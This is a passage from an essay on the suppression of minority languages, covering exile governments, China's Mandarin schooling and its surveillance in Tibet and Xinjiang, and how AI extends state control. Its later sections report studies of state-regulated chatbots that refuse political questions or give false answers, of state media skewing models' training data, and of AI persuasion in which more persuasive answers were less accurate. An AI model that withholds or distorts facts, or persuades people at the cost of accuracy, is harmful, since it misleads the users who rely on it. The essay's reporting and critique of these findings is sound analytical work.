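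Some emigrants gained high office as well as a passport. By late 2006, the presidents of all three Baltic states had grown up or made their careers in North America: Valdas Adamkus of Lithuania, Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga of Latvia and Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia.

### The Polish government-in-exile

In July 1945, Britain and the United States stopped recognizing the Polish government in London, their wartime ally, and dealt with the communists in Warsaw instead. Other countries could do the same and still accept that Poland existed as a state. An Irish official noted in a 1946 minute, printed in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, that Poland had an independent government at least in name, whereas the Soviet Union had simply annexed the Baltic states.

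That government based its claim on the constitution of 1935, which let a president name his successor in wartime. Ignacy Mościcki used this power in September 1939, after Romania interned him. His successors considered Poland still unfree and kept naming their own successors for 45 years after the war ended. Habielski's *Polish Presidents in Exile* describes these appointments and the dispute over August Zaleski, who stayed in office until his death in 1972. Zaleski's opponents thought he should have left after seven years, and in 1954 they set up a rival Council of Three, so for 18 years the exiles had two authorities that each claimed to head the same state.

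The communists exploited such weaknesses. Hugon Hanke, who became the exile prime minister in 1955, was an informer for Warsaw and returned there within weeks. In an earlier operation, the Polish secret police ran a fake resistance movement that took money and equipment from exiles and the CIA. The police announced the deception on the radio in December 1952.

The exile presidents also aged. Edward Raczyński resigned in 1986 at 95. When his successor died suddenly in July 1989, Ryszard Kaczorowski took over at 69, the same day General Jaruzelski became president in Warsaw. Kaczorowski's predecessor had chosen him partly because he knew the young Poles abroad, according to Gariwo's *Ryszard Kaczorowski*.

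The 1935 constitution did not provide for a transfer of power to someone elected in Warsaw, as the Institute of National Remembrance notes in *30 rocznica przekazania do kraju insygniów władzy II Rzeczypospolitej* (2020). Kaczorowski nevertheless gave Lech Wałęsa the presidential banner, the seals and the original text of the constitution in December 1990. Wałęsa had just won a free election and did not need them to govern, but accepting them let him present himself as heir to the pre-war presidents rather than Jaruzelski.

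### Tibetans in exile

The Dalai Lama, Tibet's highest religious leader, fled to India in March 1959 after an uprising against Chinese rule, and tens of thousands of Tibetans followed. The exile government, now called the Central Tibetan Administration, has been based in Dharamshala in northern India since 1960. India gave the refugees land for settlements and helped pay for separate schools, where young children learn in Tibetan.

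The administration counted about 128,000 Tibetans in exile in 2009, 94,000 of them in India. India later put its Tibetan population at about 85,000, as many had left for North America and Europe, where children are more likely to learn Tibetan at weekends than in school. Families in Tibet used to send children across the Himalayas to the exile schools, and 2,000 to 3,000 people a year made the journey before 2008. Tighter border controls have since cut arrivals to a few dozen a year or fewer. Exile schools can keep the language in use abroad, but they cannot replace schools at home for the roughly seven million Tibetans counted in China's 2020 census.

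The Dalai Lama gave up his political role in 2011, and about 64,000 exiles voted in the 2021 election for the administration's leader. No country recognises the administration as a government, and it does not ask for independence. Since the 1970s the Dalai Lama has sought genuine autonomy within China, which he calls the Middle Way. The two sides last held formal talks in 2010. Exile ministers told NDTV, in *Tibetan Government-in-Exile Tells World*, that they saw "no indication of an opening" and that more than 38 countries support their position on the Dalai Lama's succession. This support is weaker than the Baltic states had, because governments that accept Tibet as part of China will not accredit a Tibetan envoy.

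The Dalai Lama turned 91 in July 2026. Tibetan Buddhists believe he will be reborn, and senior monks traditionally search for the child. In July 2025 he said only his office, the Gaden Phodrang Trust, could recognise the next Dalai Lama, as Outlook India's *Dalai Lama Succession* reports. Beijing says the choice must follow its procedures. The trust's registration in India puts it outside Beijing's control, though the Chinese government now claims legal powers over China's critics abroad.

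In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, who traditionally helps to identify a new Dalai Lama. Chinese authorities took the boy into custody and installed another child in his place. Nobody outside China has been able to meet the first boy since. Lobsang Sangay, who used to lead the exile administration, predicts in The Tribune's *Beijing may use Dalai Lama succession to push border claims* that Tibetans would treat a Dalai Lama chosen by Beijing as a fake. He may be right about what they would believe, but people in Tibet already risk arrest for displaying the present Dalai Lama's picture, so they could hardly say openly which child they accepted.

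Even an undisputed successor would be a small child. If the Dalai Lama died in 2027 and the trust recognised a child born the following year, the new Dalai Lama would not turn 18 until 2046. Until then, the exile administration would have to hold together a shrinking, scattered community without the one person whom nearly all Tibetans respect.

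## Assimilation with modern technology in Xinjiang and Tibet

Since 2021, the Chinese government has told preschool teachers in Lhasa to speak Mandarin, and the Tibetan exile administration in Dharamshala has no say in this. The government also rules about 12 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where police have used cameras, phone searches and mass detention against a mostly Muslim population.

In Xinjiang and Tibet, the Chinese state intervenes in school, home, religion and private messages at the same time. Tsarist officials would have liked to do the same in Poland and Lithuania, but they lacked the schools, money and staff. China has all three as well as software, so separating the software's effect from theirs takes some care.

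### From minority languages to Mandarin

Communist China's 1954 constitution promised every nationality the freedom to use and develop its own language. Human Rights Watch's *Start with the Youngest Children*, published in May 2026, traces how schools then introduced Chinese at ever younger ages.

| Period | National rule for schools with mostly minority pupils |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Teach in the minority language whenever possible |
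| From the mid-1990s | May still teach in it, but must also teach Chinese |
| From the mid-2000s | Should move towards "bilingual education" |
| From about 2010 | Must provide "bilingual education" |
| From 2017 | Must teach Chinese, history and politics in Chinese from the first year |
| From September 2021 | Preschools must use Chinese for lessons and care |

Most local governments chose a form of "bilingual education" that taught everything in Chinese and kept the minority language as one subject, although the term could also mean teaching most subjects in the minority language. Xinjiang switched first, moving its universities to Chinese in 2002 and most of its schools and kindergartens in 2004. Qinghai, a province with many Tibetans, announced a switch for secondary schools in 2010 but delayed it for several years after Tibetan students protested.

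In January 2021 a commission of China's national legislature struck down two local laws that required schools to teach in a minority language. In August 2025 the authorities dropped Tibetan as an optional subject in the university entrance exam in the Tibet Autonomous Region, which covers roughly the western half of the Tibetan plateau. Students there no longer gain exam marks for studying Tibetan. Irish parents faced similar incentives when knowing English helped people get jobs.

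### Preschool from the age of three

In a 2021 plan, the education ministry told every preschool in China to use Mandarin during games and daily care as well as lessons. The plan does not ban Tibetan, and some private preschools in towns still hold extra sessions in it. A law passed in November 2024 made Chinese the basic language of all preschools.

Foreign researchers can rarely work in Tibet, so Human Rights Watch relied mainly on official documents, state media and the social media accounts of government offices. It also conducted seven interviews, five with scholars living abroad who had recently spent time in eastern Tibetan areas and two with Tibetans from Tibet. The government did not answer its questions. The documents are good evidence of what officials ordered and were proud of. The seven interviews can show what happened in particular families but are too few to show how common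 it was.

Preschool is voluntary under Chinese law, but the Tibet Autonomous Region reported an enrolment rate above 91% in 2024. Primary schools in its towns now routinely ask for a preschool attendance record. One mother in Lhasa wanted to keep her son at home for another year but sent him at three so that he would have the record. In the countryside, officials with enrolment targets visit reluctant families. Human Rights Watch also heard of children who started primary school without knowing Chinese and had to repeat the first year two or three times.

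The state also checks what children learn. In 2024, 180 examiners tested the Mandarin of 3,478 children from 40 preschools in Ngari, one of the region's seven prefectures. Human Rights Watch found no reports of anyone testing the children's Tibetan. Russian inspectors in Warsaw mostly looked for forbidden lessons, whereas these examiners check whether children are learning what the state wants them to.

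None of this requires AI. A government with enough teachers, buildings and examiners could have done the same in 1960.

### How quickly children stop speaking Tibetan

One mother told a visiting scholar that her five-year-old daughter had stopped speaking Tibetan a few weeks after starting preschool. Nine months later the girl still understood it but could say only single words, with great effort. She insisted that she was Chinese, not Tibetan. Her mother had chosen the more lenient of the town's two preschools, which let children speak Tibetan in the playground.

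The same scholar observed five families with preschool-age children and met only one child who spoke Tibetan well, a girl who lived in a village with her grandparents and had not started preschool.

Preschool cannot be the whole explanation. Another boy in these families had not started preschool either, and his parents spoke only Tibetan at home, but he could not make a sentence in Tibetan and knew his colours and numbers only in Chinese. A 2021 survey of 270 young people in the far west of the region, where relatively few Chinese live, found that 88% mainly watched Chinese-language television and about 54% spoke Chinese with their siblings. In Tianzhu, a county much closer to Chinese-speaking areas, 62% of the 466 Tibetans in a 2014 study could not speak Tibetan. The 2021 plan probably sped up a language shift that had already begun, but measuring the effect would require surveys of the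 same places before and after the plan.

Some families have responded by making more effort to teach Tibetan, as cultural substitution predicts. In one village, elders try to pass on as much Tibetan as they can before a child reaches school age. One father planned to send his son to preschool for only the last year before primary school. Another family made its children speak Tibetan to each other, but they stopped when their parents left. These children had the same problem as pupils of Irish, who had few people to speak it with after class.

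Parents who try to organise beyond their own household take a much greater risk. The penalties are harsher than the fine a Polish peasant risked for secretly teaching reading in the 1880s. Tashi Wangchuk got five years in prison after a New York Times reporter filmed him trying to petition for more teaching in Tibetan. In May 2024 the authorities detained 20 Tibetans in Golog, Qinghai, reportedly for promoting their language and culture. One of them, the village leader Gonpo Namgyal, died three days after his release, apparently from torture.

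### Boarding schools and the disputed numbers

Since 2001 the government has closed many small rural schools throughout China and moved their pupils to larger ones, often in county towns. Many of these pupils on the Tibetan plateau have to board because the schools are so far from their homes.

The Tibet Action Institute, a campaign group, used official statistics to estimate in 2021 that 800,000 to 900,000 Tibetan children were in primary and secondary boarding schools. Human Rights Watch considers that range credible. In 2023 three United Nations experts put the number at around one million. Chinese officials object mainly to the claim that the state forces children to board, saying that families choose it freely and that it suits a thinly populated region. But a family whose village school has closed has little choice, even if nobody comes to take the child away.

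Much less is known about younger boarders, and no reliable count of them exists. Chinese media have mentioned 13 preschools with boarding facilities in Tibetan areas. Gyal Lo, a Tibetan education expert who now lives in North America, says he visited more than 50 between 2017 and 2020, but the names and details of nearly all of them are not public.

At these preschools, a child typically leaves home on Sunday afternoon and returns on Friday. She spends two days a week with her parents instead of seven evenings, so they have much less time to teach her. In the model of parental effort described earlier, boarding makes it harder for parents to teach at home, while Mandarin lessons change whom the child meets outside the home.

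### Requests to speak Chinese at home

Tibetan parents can still undo some of the effect of Mandarin preschooling by speaking Tibetan at home, and some Chinese researchers complain that they do. In 2022 the education ministry told schools nationwide to run activities called "small hands holding big hands", in which children take Mandarin home to their parents. A preschool in Chamdo, in eastern Tibet, asked families to speak Mandarin at home and to use "civilized language", which implied that Tibetan was less civilized.

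Human Rights Watch says in its summary that some parents had to provide videos of themselves speaking Chinese with their children. Its detailed evidence consists of videos published by preschools and local media, and written requests to speak Chinese. This evidence clearly shows that preschools asked parents to change their speech, but it shows less clearly how many demanded proof or what happened to parents who refused. Still, a phone video would let a teacher check on a conversation at home, whereas a tsarist inspector would have had to be there in person.

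From late 2017, the Chinese state assigned more than a million officials to make regular stays with rural, mostly Muslim families in Xinjiang. The officials taught Chinese, talked about party policy and reported on their hosts' religious habits. A Uyghur mother who wanted to teach her son a prayer had to wait until the official had gone, and then trust the boy not to repeat it during the next visit.

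### Cameras, phones and camps in Xinjiang

The Chinese government describes its campaign in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism. Uyghur militants had carried out deadly attacks there and elsewhere in China, and in 2014 the government began a "strike hard" campaign. The government soon treated ordinary religious practice as a warning sign.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the system as a combination of facial-recognition cameras across the region, compulsory surveillance apps on phones, and "predictive policing" that used mass data to flag suspicious behaviour. At checkpoints, police scanned faces and identity cards and inspected phones. Software on the phones searched for files whose digital fingerprints matched a police list.

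Police sent much of this information to a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that officers were investigating people for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The platform could flag people, but officers still had to visit them, question them and decide what to do next.

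During one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", their name for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

The phone searches covered even more people. Human Rights Watch later analysed police data from Ürümqi, the regional capital, and found nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. The searches found listed files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. More than half of the matched files were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. The searches can still affect people whose phones had no matches, because they have good reason to delete their recordings before the next checkpoint.

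Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) repeats the estimate that the authorities have detained a million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims in camps since late 2016. Some camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of people remain in prison. China calls the camps vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all trainees had graduated. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

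The state also imprisoned people many other families learned from. Uyghur Hjelp, an organisation in Norway, recorded 449 cases of detained Uyghur intellectuals between 2016 and 2022. They include the anthropologist Rahile Dawut, who documented shrines and folk traditions and is serving a life sentence, and the novelist Perhat Tursun, who was sentenced to 16 years. The Soviet killing of Polish officers and intellectuals at Katyn similarly limited what the next generation could learn.

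All of this depended on people as well as technology. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in the year to mid-2017, and people had to build and guard the camps. A leaked list from Karakax county gives officials' reasons for detaining more than 300 people, including wearing a veil, having too many children and applying for a passport. A neighbour or a clerk could have reported most of these things. Mass repression was also possible before computers, as in the Soviet deportations from the Baltic states in 1949.

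The platform let Xinjiang's police keep sorting the people they had not detained. After a Soviet deportation, those left behind could speak freely again among people they trusted, but a Uyghur who came home from a camp still had to pass the cameras and hand over their phone.

### Language models that read Uyghur and Tibetan

For a long time, software could not translate Tibetan messages well for officers who knew only Chinese. General-purpose language models made in China, including DeepSeek's, still handle minority languages poorly. These models learn from large amounts of text, and companies have little commercial reason to collect it for languages with a few million speakers in a country of 1.4 billion.

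The state has therefore paid for the work itself. According to Ryan and colleagues, the education ministry set up a laboratory in 2023 at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory says its goal is to meet the country's needs for "ethnic unity and development". Its research on monitoring online opinion aims to produce a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The platform would collect posts (including pictures, emoticons and videos), group them by topic, estimate the feelings they express and give officials early warnings. The state has also funded a second centre at the university to track topics that spread between Tibetan and Chinese posts.

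The laboratories, their funding and their aims are well documented, mostly on their own websites. Ryan and colleagues say the government is developing these tools and in some cases already testing them, but they do not show that police use such a platform to read private messages, or how often it would get their meaning wrong. Laboratories have an incentive to promise what their funders want. Chinese companies were still advertising for human reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, so the software evidently could not yet do the job alone.

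The laboratory wants to analyse posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as well as from minority regions within China. More than a million people in Central Asia and Turkey speak Uyghur, and a model trained to analyse Uyghur posts from Kashgar could also be used on posts from Istanbul.

The same study describes the satellite Xinjiang Jiaotong-01, which analyses images on board, as allowing continuous surveillance of the region. This claim is weaker, because the satellite's orbit takes it over a given place at about the same time each day. Its pictures can show traffic or a new building, but they cannot be used to track a person's movements.

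A model that reads Tibetan can also help people use the language. DeepZang, a Tibetan-language model developed in China, takes its name from *Zang*, the Chinese word for Tibetan. A pupil whose school no longer teaches in Tibetan could practise with such a model, or ask it the questions she would otherwise have to ask in Chinese. But Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to harm the national image. A service under those rules could help her with Tibetan verbs, but not give her an honest account of why the Dalai Lama left. In June 2025 the party committee and city government of Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan models and linked it to the region's "long-term stability". (Tibetans in exile have built tools of their own, which the next section describes.)

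### The Ethnic Unity law

On 12 March 2026 China's legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions (JURIST, *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*, 2026). The law took effect on 1 July. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and other places already had similar local rules, and the new law extended them to the whole country.

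| Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Schools | Mandarin as the main language, starting in preschool, with pupils able to basically master it by about 15 |
| Obstruction | Penalties for anyone who obstructs people from learning or using Mandarin |
| Parents | Guide children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese people |
| Signs | Give Chinese characters prominence over minority scripts |
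| Housing | Local authorities work towards ethnic integration |
| People abroad | Liability for undermining "ethnic unity" or creating "ethnic division" |

The rule on obstruction matters most for families and informal teachers. Its broad wording suggests that officials could use it against a father who keeps his son out of a Mandarin preschool, or a monk who teaches Tibetan during the holidays, though they are not known to have done so. The rule on parents, which gives them a legal duty to teach their children to love the ruling party, goes further than most of the school policies in this history. Prussia, for example, made Polish children pray in German at school but put no such duty on their parents.

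The new ethnic unity law did not repeal the 1984 autonomy law, which still directs minority schools to use their own languages whenever possible. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* notes that the older law also warns against chauvinism by the Han, China's ethnic majority, and that the new one does not. A Tibetan school that relied on the 1984 law would now risk losing in court.

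Mixed housing could weaken a language even if officials give no orders about language. If they move Chinese-speaking families onto a Tibetan street, the children will probably play in Chinese because they all speak it. Critics quoted in the press fear that the authorities will also use this provision to relocate minority families.

The law's provision on people abroad reaches the exile institutions that earlier subjugated peoples could rely on. Chinese police cannot normally arrest a Uyghur teacher in Istanbul, but they can visit her parents. James Leibold, a scholar of China's ethnic policies, expects the law to encourage self-censorship and discourage travel among researchers, journalists and activists (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *China tells its ethnic minorities to integrate or face consequences*). The Soviet Union put similar pressure on relatives, but in 1960 frightened relatives could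 not make video calls to Baltic diplomats in Washington.

The best-known prosecution since July may not fall under the new law, and China could have taken every step against the defendant and his family without it. Police in Xinjiang arrested Zhengis Reskhan, an ethnic Kazakh writer of satire and children's books, on 19 March 2026, a week after the law passed but more than three months before it took effect. They told his family that he had "extremist thoughts" and had "undermined ethnic unity". In November, his family learned that a court had tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. The authorities have not disclosed the charges, and Human Rights Watch could not independently verify the details. The authorities had already removed his books from local libraries and shops around 2018. They have also pressed his relatives to cut contact with his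 son, who is seeking refuge in Norway and has spoken to the media.

Local governments are still working out how to apply it. Xinjiang passed a regional draft on 12 November, and the national commission for ethnic affairs is preparing a five-year plan.

### Beijing's case

Chinese officials argue that Mandarin helps minority children find better jobs and take part in national life, according to Ynet's *China’s new unity law turns minority identity into a legal threat*. They deny that their policies weaken local cultures. In the National People's Congress's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), Zhu Yafeng of Xinjiang University says the law promotes a common language while preserving each group's cultural roots. The Week's *What is in China’s new ‘ethnic unity’ law?* reports that officials also say they consulted minority representatives when drafting the law.

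The argument about jobs is serious, because a Tibetan who speaks no Chinese has few prospects outside her village. Human Rights Watch accepts that many urban parents want their children to learn the language, and some families send their children to Mandarin preschools willingly. But opinion is divided. In a 2020 informal online poll in Ngaba, a Tibetan area of Sichuan, 97% of about 28,000 voters favoured teaching in Tibetan. People who cared enough to vote were probably not typical, and the result comes from a photograph that an exile group obtained.

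The need for jobs does not justify ending instruction in Tibetan, because schools can teach Chinese well alongside it. Mongolian students in Inner Mongolia long studied mainly in Mongolian while also learning Chinese, and they became highly bilingual. Giving up a language also does not guarantee a job. The linguists Wang Haoyu and He Junfang found that young Tibetans in Tianzhu switched to Chinese to escape prejudice and find work, but this often failed.

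The claim that local languages will not suffer is harder to defend. Ma Rong, a prominent Chinese social scientist and one of the scholars behind the policy, no longer accepts it. He had done more than almost anyone to promote a shared national identity over separate ethnic ones, but in 2019 he warned that teaching minority children in Chinese would inevitably affect how well they learned their mother tongue. He proposed reopening schools that taught in minority languages and having Chinese pupils learn those languages too.

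The following year the government extended Chinese-language teaching in Inner Mongolia. Parents kept their children out of school, and there were widespread protests. Officials assured them that only three subjects would switch to Chinese, but then switched the rest as well.

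## What AI adds to control of schools, media and private communication

Officials in Inner Mongolia changed the language of the region's schools without using AI. Two studies of Chinese university students show how much a government could already do with new textbooks and an internet filter, so they are a useful baseline for judging what AI adds.

### Textbooks and the firewall

Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students from the same province who started high school a year apart could learn from different books. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups by surveying nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. The new books shifted views of government and the economy by about 10–20% of a standard deviation in the direction the state wanted. Students who had used them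 trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were warier of free markets. Their trust in banks and in people generally did not change, which suggests the books had not simply made them more trusting overall.

The government also wanted the books to promote a national identity that bridged China's ethnic groups. Cantoni and colleagues found no significant effect on this identity, but most students at Peking University are Han, and a Tibetan pupil might react differently to the same book.

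China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign news sites, but in the mid-2010s anyone could get round it with tools that cost at most $25 a month. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether students in Beijing would read foreign news if the tools were free. Nearly half never used them in 18 months, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news sites. Other students got the free tools plus newsletters about foreign media and small rewards for answering news quizzes during the first four months. They began to read foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped. About 23% of them later paid to keep their access.

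Reading changed what they believed. Their trust in the government was 21% lower than that of students without such exposure, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment. But they passed on little of what they had learned. A student whose roommate knew about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

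A filter that people can get around can therefore still work if few of them look for what it blocks. Smugglers had customers among Lithuanian peasants under the tsar because the peasants already wanted prayer books in their own alphabet. Children who have never heard that anything is missing are less likely to look for it, like the students in Beijing.

### Listening to everyone

Police in the past could monitor only a sample of private communication because a person had to read each letter or listen to each call. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. By a common estimate, they opened as many as 90,000 letters a day. They could tap only a small share of telephones at once, and they had to choose whose mail to open before they knew what was in it.

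Software can now turn speech into text, translate it and search the result for a name or a topic. Suppose that seven million people each send ten one-minute voice messages a day. Listening to all 70 million would take about 146,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Suppose also that one message in 100,000 interests the police, and that software flags 90% of those messages and 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 350,000 messages, which about 730 officers could check in one shift, at a minute per message. Transcribing a day's messages would cost $420,000 at the $0.006 a minute that OpenAI charged in 2023. A state with its own computers would probably pay less.

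Only about one in 560 of the flagged messages would contain what the police were looking for. Police who had to justify each case in court would be embarrassed by such an error rate, but the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that a police state would care much less. False alarms mostly harm innocent people, and those who cannot tell which words are safe may stop writing about anything sensitive.

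The software's misses protect people more than its false alarms do. Friends can make detection harder by using nicknames, mixing dialects or referring to something they both remember. Transcription is also much less accurate in languages with few recordings to learn from. If poor Tibetan software wrongly flagged 5% of messages instead of 0.5%, checking them would take about 7,300 officers, which is expensive but far cheaper than having people listen to everything.

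Stored transcripts also let police search what people said before they came under suspicion. The Stasi could not listen to a call it had not recorded, but a state that keeps every message from 2026 could search those of a teacher it first suspects in 2030. Anyone who wants to be safe then has to guess what the authorities will later forbid.

Monitoring software can search only the messages and speech it can obtain. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decode a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it, though police can still search the phone. WeChat, China's main messaging service, does not offer this encryption. Conversations in person leave no record unless a microphone picks them up. But a Tibetan child at boarding school may hear from her parents mostly by phone on weekdays, so monitoring would reach families that boarding has already separated.

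AI could change private communication more than schools or media, because private communication was protected mainly by a shortage of people to listen to it. There is still no public proof that any state, including China, uses AI to read the messages of an entire minority.

### Chatbots that refuse or invent

A blocked website, like the empty frame in Polish processions, at least shows that something is missing. A chatbot can give a fluent answer that leaves out forbidden facts, and a reader who does not already know them has no reason to look further.

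Companies in China must register public AI services with the internet regulator before launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Ryan and colleagues explain that a national standard issued in 2025 requires these companies to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must then check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

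The finished model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics. It must also refuse fewer than 5% of permitted questions, such as neutral ones about culture or history, so a company cannot comply by making a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. A companion set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek, the newest of them, refused about 36% of the time. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models refused far less often on less sensitive topics, so poor technology is an unlikely explanation. The study cannot prove that regulation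 caused the refusals, and its models date from 2023 and early 2025.

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models from other countries also invent facts, so it is unclear whether censorship caused this mistake. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the American models, though some Chinese models fell within that range.

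*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a September 2026 preprint, reports that Chinese models refuse requests involving collective action substantially more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed activity is lawful and supports the government. It also finds that they refuse 42% of anti-government requests with little potential to mobilise anyone. Estonia's dissidents needed meeting places, leaflets and a date that people would remember. A chatbot that will discuss a grievance but will not help plan a gathering withholds the help a movement needs most.

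Russian systems behave similarly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions asked in Russian about political figures. It cautions that some refusals mean only that the model lacks information about the person.

### Pictures and human censors

Photographs used to be harder to censor automatically than words. Ryan and colleagues showed AI models 200 images, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and asked them to describe each image and its likely meaning. Chinese models often refused or left out the political content. Refusals were especially common through providers based in Singapore, but they also occurred on American servers, so at least some of the censorship is built into the models.

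Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. DeepSeek's image model was harder to judge, because it may not have recognised what some pictures meant. ChatGPT also moderated its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open. A grandchild who asks a censored model about an old photograph of a banned flag might learn only the flag's colours.

AI has made ordinary online censorship much faster. Chinese systems scan large volumes of posts and delete banned material within seconds, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies that could not build their own. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. Engineers who spoke to the Hong Kong-founded magazine Initium compared the work to Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing new allusions.

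In media, AI mainly makes existing control cheaper and faster. Before AI, China could already close a newspaper or remove a post. The larger change is that a censored AI service can now answer the private questions people used to ask a teacher, a priest or a grandmother.

### State media in foreign models

A government can also influence chatbots it does not regulate, because companies train them on internet text and states publish a great deal of it for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training collection for passages that matched state-scripted news or a Communist Party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and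 institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A company that excluded official websites would still take in most of this material, because other sites had copied it.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave an open model from Meta extra training on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who did not know which answer was which found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China than its English one in 75% of pairs. On questions unrelated to China, the judges showed no preference.

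Similarly, a comparison of 37 countries found that where the media were less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Other differences between countries could contribute to this correlation, and most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at higher rates. This suggests that the material is still in their training data, but it does not measure how favourable their answers are.

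Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mostly in one country. They did not test this on Tibetan or Uyghur, but Tibetan fits well because most of its speakers live in China. A model trained on censored text can learn false claims from it. For example, a model trained on Estonia's legal press in 1980 would have learned that Estonia had asked to join the Soviet Union. Tibetan newspapers and books published in exile therefore have a new use, because they are some of the only uncensored Tibetan text a model can learn from.

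### Writing in somebody else's style

A model can pull people towards a dominant culture without any government intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people, about half of them Indian and half American, to write short English texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some participants saw AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions tended towards pizza and Christmas, and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The Indians also had to correct more of the suggestions, so they benefited less from them.

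AI writing assistants can affect people's opinions as well as their style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), some of the 1,506 participants wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a question about social media. These participants were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

Both experiments were short and in English, so they cannot show what years of such help would do to a small language. But a Tibetan whose phone completes her sentences well in Chinese and badly in Tibetan has one more reason to write in Chinese. In the model of competing languages, this would lower the status of Tibetan without any new law.

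### Persuasion and identity

A government could also use chatbots to argue with people directly. In the largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. A conversation changed opinions 41–52% more than a written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect remained. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

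Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

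These experiments measure opinions, and an identity is much harder to change. Someone can change her mind about a tax in ten minutes without losing a friend, but a Tibetan who decided she was Chinese would still have Tibetan parents, neighbours and memories. She would also know who controls the chatbot, whereas most participants in Britain had no reason to think an enemy controlled theirs. The American ban on German backfired, and China's new textbooks had no significant effect on national identity.

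Even so, changing parents' opinion of a language may be enough to stop them from passing it on. Irish parents gave up the language while still feeling Irish. If a chatbot convinced Tibetan parents that Tibetan would not help their children, they would value teaching it less, even if the chatbot never mentioned their identity.

Nobody has tested how talking to a state's chatbot every day from the age of three affects a child. The month-long follow-up measured the effects of a single conversation between strangers, so it is a poor guide to the effects of twelve years of school.

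AI teaching could matter most to a ruler who has too few teachers, as tsarist Russia did in Poland. In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary pupils who practised English with a chatbot after school, with teachers present, did better in tests than pupils who did not take part. This suggests that chatbots can help fill such gaps. China already has enough teachers to give Tibetan children lessons in Mandarin, so AI would help the state less with teaching them than with tracking each child's progress.

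### Tibetan chatbots in Lhasa and Dharamshala

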